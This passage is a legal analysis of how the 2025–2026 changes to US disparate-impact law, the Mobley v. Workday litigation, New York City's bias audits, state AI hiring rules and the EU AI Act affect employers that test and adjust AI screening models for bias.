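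In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. A worker has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, and can sue once the agency closes it. Closing these charges therefore ended the investigations but left the workers free to sue. An applicant rejected by a model can seldom tell how it treated other people, while an investigator can demand records that show this before any lawsuit starts.

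The EEOC did not yet have enough members to vote to rescind its formal rules. According to the law firm Constangy's *The Big Ten*, it regained a quorum in October 2025, when Trump appointed a second Republican commissioner.

### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

The EEOC's chair then asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on 9 June, concludes that they are not. The office argues that because nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, employers who fear liability for effects alone will make decisions based on race to avoid it. In its view, the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that would be unlawful for the government itself.

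The office did not call section 703(k) unconstitutional. It proposed to read the section as a way of detecting hidden intent, and it changed each of the three steps to fit:

- The applicant must prove that the particular practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related.
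- The applicant must then prove that an alternative would have less impact and work just as well, taking cost into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The second change matters most to people who build screening models. One example is the employer whose unadjusted model predicts recruiters' past decisions and has an adverse impact ratio of 0.6.

| | Under the Uniform Guidelines | Under the 2026 opinion |
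|---|---|---|
| What the employer must show about the model | Evidence that its scores relate to job performance | That using it is a reasonable way to choose applicants |
| If a rejected applicant from group B sues | The employer will probably lose | The employer will probably win |
| Could the employer cite a strong basis in evidence for adjusting the model? | Probably | Probably not |

The model is the same in both columns, but an employer that adjusts it has a plausible defence under the first reading and may have none under the second.

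The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office presumes that aptitude tests and high school graduation, among other requirements, are job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down those two requirements in that case. Duke Power's belief that they would generally improve its workforce would probably satisfy the office's standard. In 1991 Congress also required the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness and business necessity, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely reverses that burden.

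The office's best support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court reinterpreted the part of the Voting Rights Act that bans certain discriminatory results, making a state liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants the same approach for Title VII. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replies that *Callais* concerned a district drawn deliberately by race, while Title VII's employment provisions are race-neutral. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, also points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact, so an employer may keep a requirement that is necessary for the job. She is right about the law, but she doesn't fully answer the worry about incentives, because an employer often can't tell in advance whether a court will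 accept its justification and may adjust its results to be safe.

The office weakened the duty and also objected to the adjustments themselves. Citing *Callais* and Justice Alito's dissent in the Fairfax school case, it wrote that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination when an employer takes them to alter its racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group "who are balanced down". A builder who adds a penalty to equalise selection rates fits that description. The Supreme Court has not yet adopted Alito's position, though it may say more about it in the Montgomery County case.

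The two parts of the opinion conflict when a builder chooses between equally accurate models, say one with a ratio of 0.62 and another with 0.85. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer that refuses an equally effective alternative invites the inference that it wanted the disparity. But an employer that adopts the alternative because its disparity is smaller has taken a neutral step to alter the racial balance, which the office calls discrimination. The office does not resolve this conflict. The most sensible answer is that if refusing an equally effective alternative is evidence of discrimination, accepting it can't also be discrimination. Choosing between equally accurate models would then be defensible even under this opinion, but using a penalty that reduces accuracy would not.

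### The affirmative action rules and the workforce reports

Three weeks after the opinion, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 affirmative action rules, effective 6 July 2026. The rescission removed official support for Bent's proposal to treat adjustments made before launch as affirmative action.

The 1979 rules also gave employers a defence in court, because Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretation. *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Venable, explains that employers can no longer rely on the rules in this way. But the statute preserves the defence for actions taken before a rescission. An employer may therefore still have the defence for adjusting a model in 2025 under a written affirmative action plan, but not for making the same adjustment in August 2026.

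The EEOC's rescission of its guidance did not make affirmative action illegal. The law firm AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* notes that Title VII and the case law are unchanged, and J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) says the same of *Weber* and *Johnson*. However, the Office of Legal Counsel hinted that more recent decisions might have fatally undercut *Weber*.

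On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. Employers with at least 100 staff, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file them since 1966. The majority's view is that the reports may promote discrimination, because some employers wrongly think they are allowed to act on race or sex to correct an imbalance (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, said the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers". The EEOC held a hearing on 11 August and took comments until 24 August (EEOC, 2026).

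The proposal would not stop anyone from testing a screening model, because the reports cover employees, not applicants. It would matter more to an employer relying on *Weber* and *Johnson*, because the employer has to show a manifest imbalance in its workforce. It would still know its own numbers but would lose a public source of figures on other employers in its industry.

### Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines

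The EEOC's regulatory agenda for the coming year listed ten planned actions, including rescinding the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Seyfarth, another law firm, describes two linked initiatives on the Guidelines, both only agenda entries at that point.

In October 2026 the EEOC sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the target as decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Given the agenda, these are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines. On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind separate guidance on criminal records, which dates only from 2012 and ceased to apply at once. White House review is the latest reported step for the Uniform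 Guidelines, and the EEOC's version stays in force until the agency publishes a final rule.

Even if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, the three other agencies that adopted them with it could continue to use them, as the National Law Review notes. But those agencies may rescind them too. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion.

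A builder would mainly lose an official statement that employers should look for alternatives with less impact. An employer that adjusts a model after the rescission could no longer say it was following government advice, which would weaken the argument for reading the design passage in *Ricci* broadly. The four-fifths rule would also lose its official status, but experts could still calculate the ratio, and courts have never treated it as conclusive.

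On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, the White House renewed the EEOC's approval to collect information under their record-keeping provisions until 30 June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants to identify their race and sex. A builder needs those answers to calculate an adverse impact ratio.

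### What the agencies cannot repeal

Only Congress can repeal section 703(k). The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the June opinion doesn't amend Title VII or remove private claims or claims under state law. The law firm Epstein Becker Green adds that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

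Private lawsuits were always the larger risk for most employers. The EEOC received more than 88,000 charges in the 2025 fiscal year, by Greene's account. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the 2026 fiscal year and a similar number the year before, or roughly one for every 900 charges. But the EEOC's cases could matter when no individual had the means to sue. Burrows cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company rejected because of a test, although many had already done the work successfully.

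An employer that stops testing because the current government has lost interest also risks later challenges. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge each new use of a practice that has a disparate impact, even if the employer adopted it years earlier. A model put into use in 2026 could still be rejecting applicants in 2029, when another administration may see its duties differently. Former agency leaders have called the June opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

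After these developments, an employer can still lose a private disparate-impact suit over an unadjusted model, but the federal government may regard adjusting it as intentional discrimination. The safest adjustment is still one that corrects a demonstrable fault in the data or the target variable.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private lawsuit over screening models is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, after applying without success for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He alleged that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026).

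In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected part of Workday's first defence, that it is not anyone's employer. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims go ahead.

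Section 703(k) doesn't mention vendors, so if higher courts accept Lin's reasoning, a vendor whose software rejects applicants for employers will have a new legal reason to test and adjust it. The same reasoning should expose the vendor to disparate-treatment claims from applicants who lose out because of an adjustment.

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, which allowed people across the country to be told of the case and join it. This early stage requires much less proof than a trial, and she did not find that the software discriminates. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that she refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she also kept claims under California law in the case because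 Workday has its headquarters there.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes, which it said would "sweep in millions of applicants", and asked Lin to break up the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises both filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match a vacancy, and bring past applicants to recruiters' attention. Workday replies that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. The hearing on the age collective is set for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring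 Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Workday's argument has some technical merit, because the disparity a model produces depends partly on the applicant pool. But if a feature relies on a proxy for age or race, every employer that uses the feature is using the same proxy, even if the size of the effect varies. Splitting the case into thousands of individual suits would also make it much harder to prove, since a single applicant's rejections are weak evidence of how a model treats a group.

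The change in federal policy affects the age claim less than the others, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion. Builders also have a freedom over age that they lack over race and sex, because the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age statute does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. A builder who adjusts a model to advance more people over 40 therefore faces little risk of claims from younger applicants under that statute, though some state laws protect them.

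Lin has not had to decide whether Workday could lawfully have adjusted its software to avoid a disparity. The case could still produce the first detailed evidence of how much the vendor of a widely used product tested for disparities and what it did about them.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the most specific testing rule. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

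For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may be a poor guide to outcomes at an employer that interviews only the top few applicants, because a stricter cut-off usually lowers the ratio of the lower-scoring group's share to the higher-scoring group's.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, but publishing it gives rejected applicants the first part of a disparate-impact claim. A builder who wants to avoid that has a strong incentive to test the model privately and adjust it before sending it to the auditor. The audit requirement therefore encourages adjustment but gives no legal protection for it.

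Enforcement has been weak. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, so an employer can decide for itself that recruiters still make the decisions and that it needs no audit. The penalty can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but Mills notes that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

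### State rules

California does not require employers to test for bias, but testing can help them in court. Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. When a court considers a claim or a defence, it may take into account whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. An employer that found a ratio of 0.6 and did nothing may be worse off than one that never tested. Employers must also keep the relevant data for four years. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by July 2026 California legislators were considering further bills on testing and transparency.

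PYMNTS also describes a Stanford University study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The platform recommended Black and Asian applicants less often than others. If it had recommended all racial groups at the same rate, about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced, or about 1% of the total. The study supports testing products in use, but equal rates are only a benchmark. Whether the disparity was unlawful depends on how well the recommendations predicted performance in each job.

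An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell applicants when they use AI. It also forbids using postal codes as a proxy for a protected group. That provision is aimed at employers who exclude people by neighbourhood, but a builder who gives extra points to everyone from the east of a city to raise group B's scores could also violate it.

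New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules in December 2025 on how disparate-impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated hiring tools. Employers there will face much the same claims whatever happens to the federal guidelines. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. An employer could hardly have escaped Title VII by blaming its software anyway, though Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. None of these three states requires an audit like New York City's.

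Colorado came closest to expressly permitting adjustments. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded testing one's own system for bias, and using a system solely to expand an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, due to apply from January 2027. The new law focuses on notices, explanations and human review instead of a general duty to prevent discrimination.

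The lost exception would have helped builders less than it seems. Expanding a pool most naturally means finding more applicants, as in *Duffy v. Wolle*, and it is unclear whether the exception would have covered changing how a model scores people already in the pool. It also could not have protected anyone from a federal claim, because Section 708 of Title VII preserves state discrimination laws except those that "require or permit" something Title VII forbids.

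The same section limits how employers can use every other state or city rule as a justification. An employer can't defend disparate treatment by arguing that California expected it to respond to a bad test result. The employer probably needs no such defence if it responded by removing a faulty feature for everyone, but no state rule can justify giving one group a lower cut-off.

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

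The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses whether builders may hold data on race at all, a practical problem that US builders also face. The Act classes systems that filter job applications as high-risk. Article 10(5) lets providers of such systems process sensitive data, including ethnicity and health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data in EU law, so the ordinary privacy rules apply to them. EU and national equality law, not this article, determines which corrections are lawful. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December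 2027.
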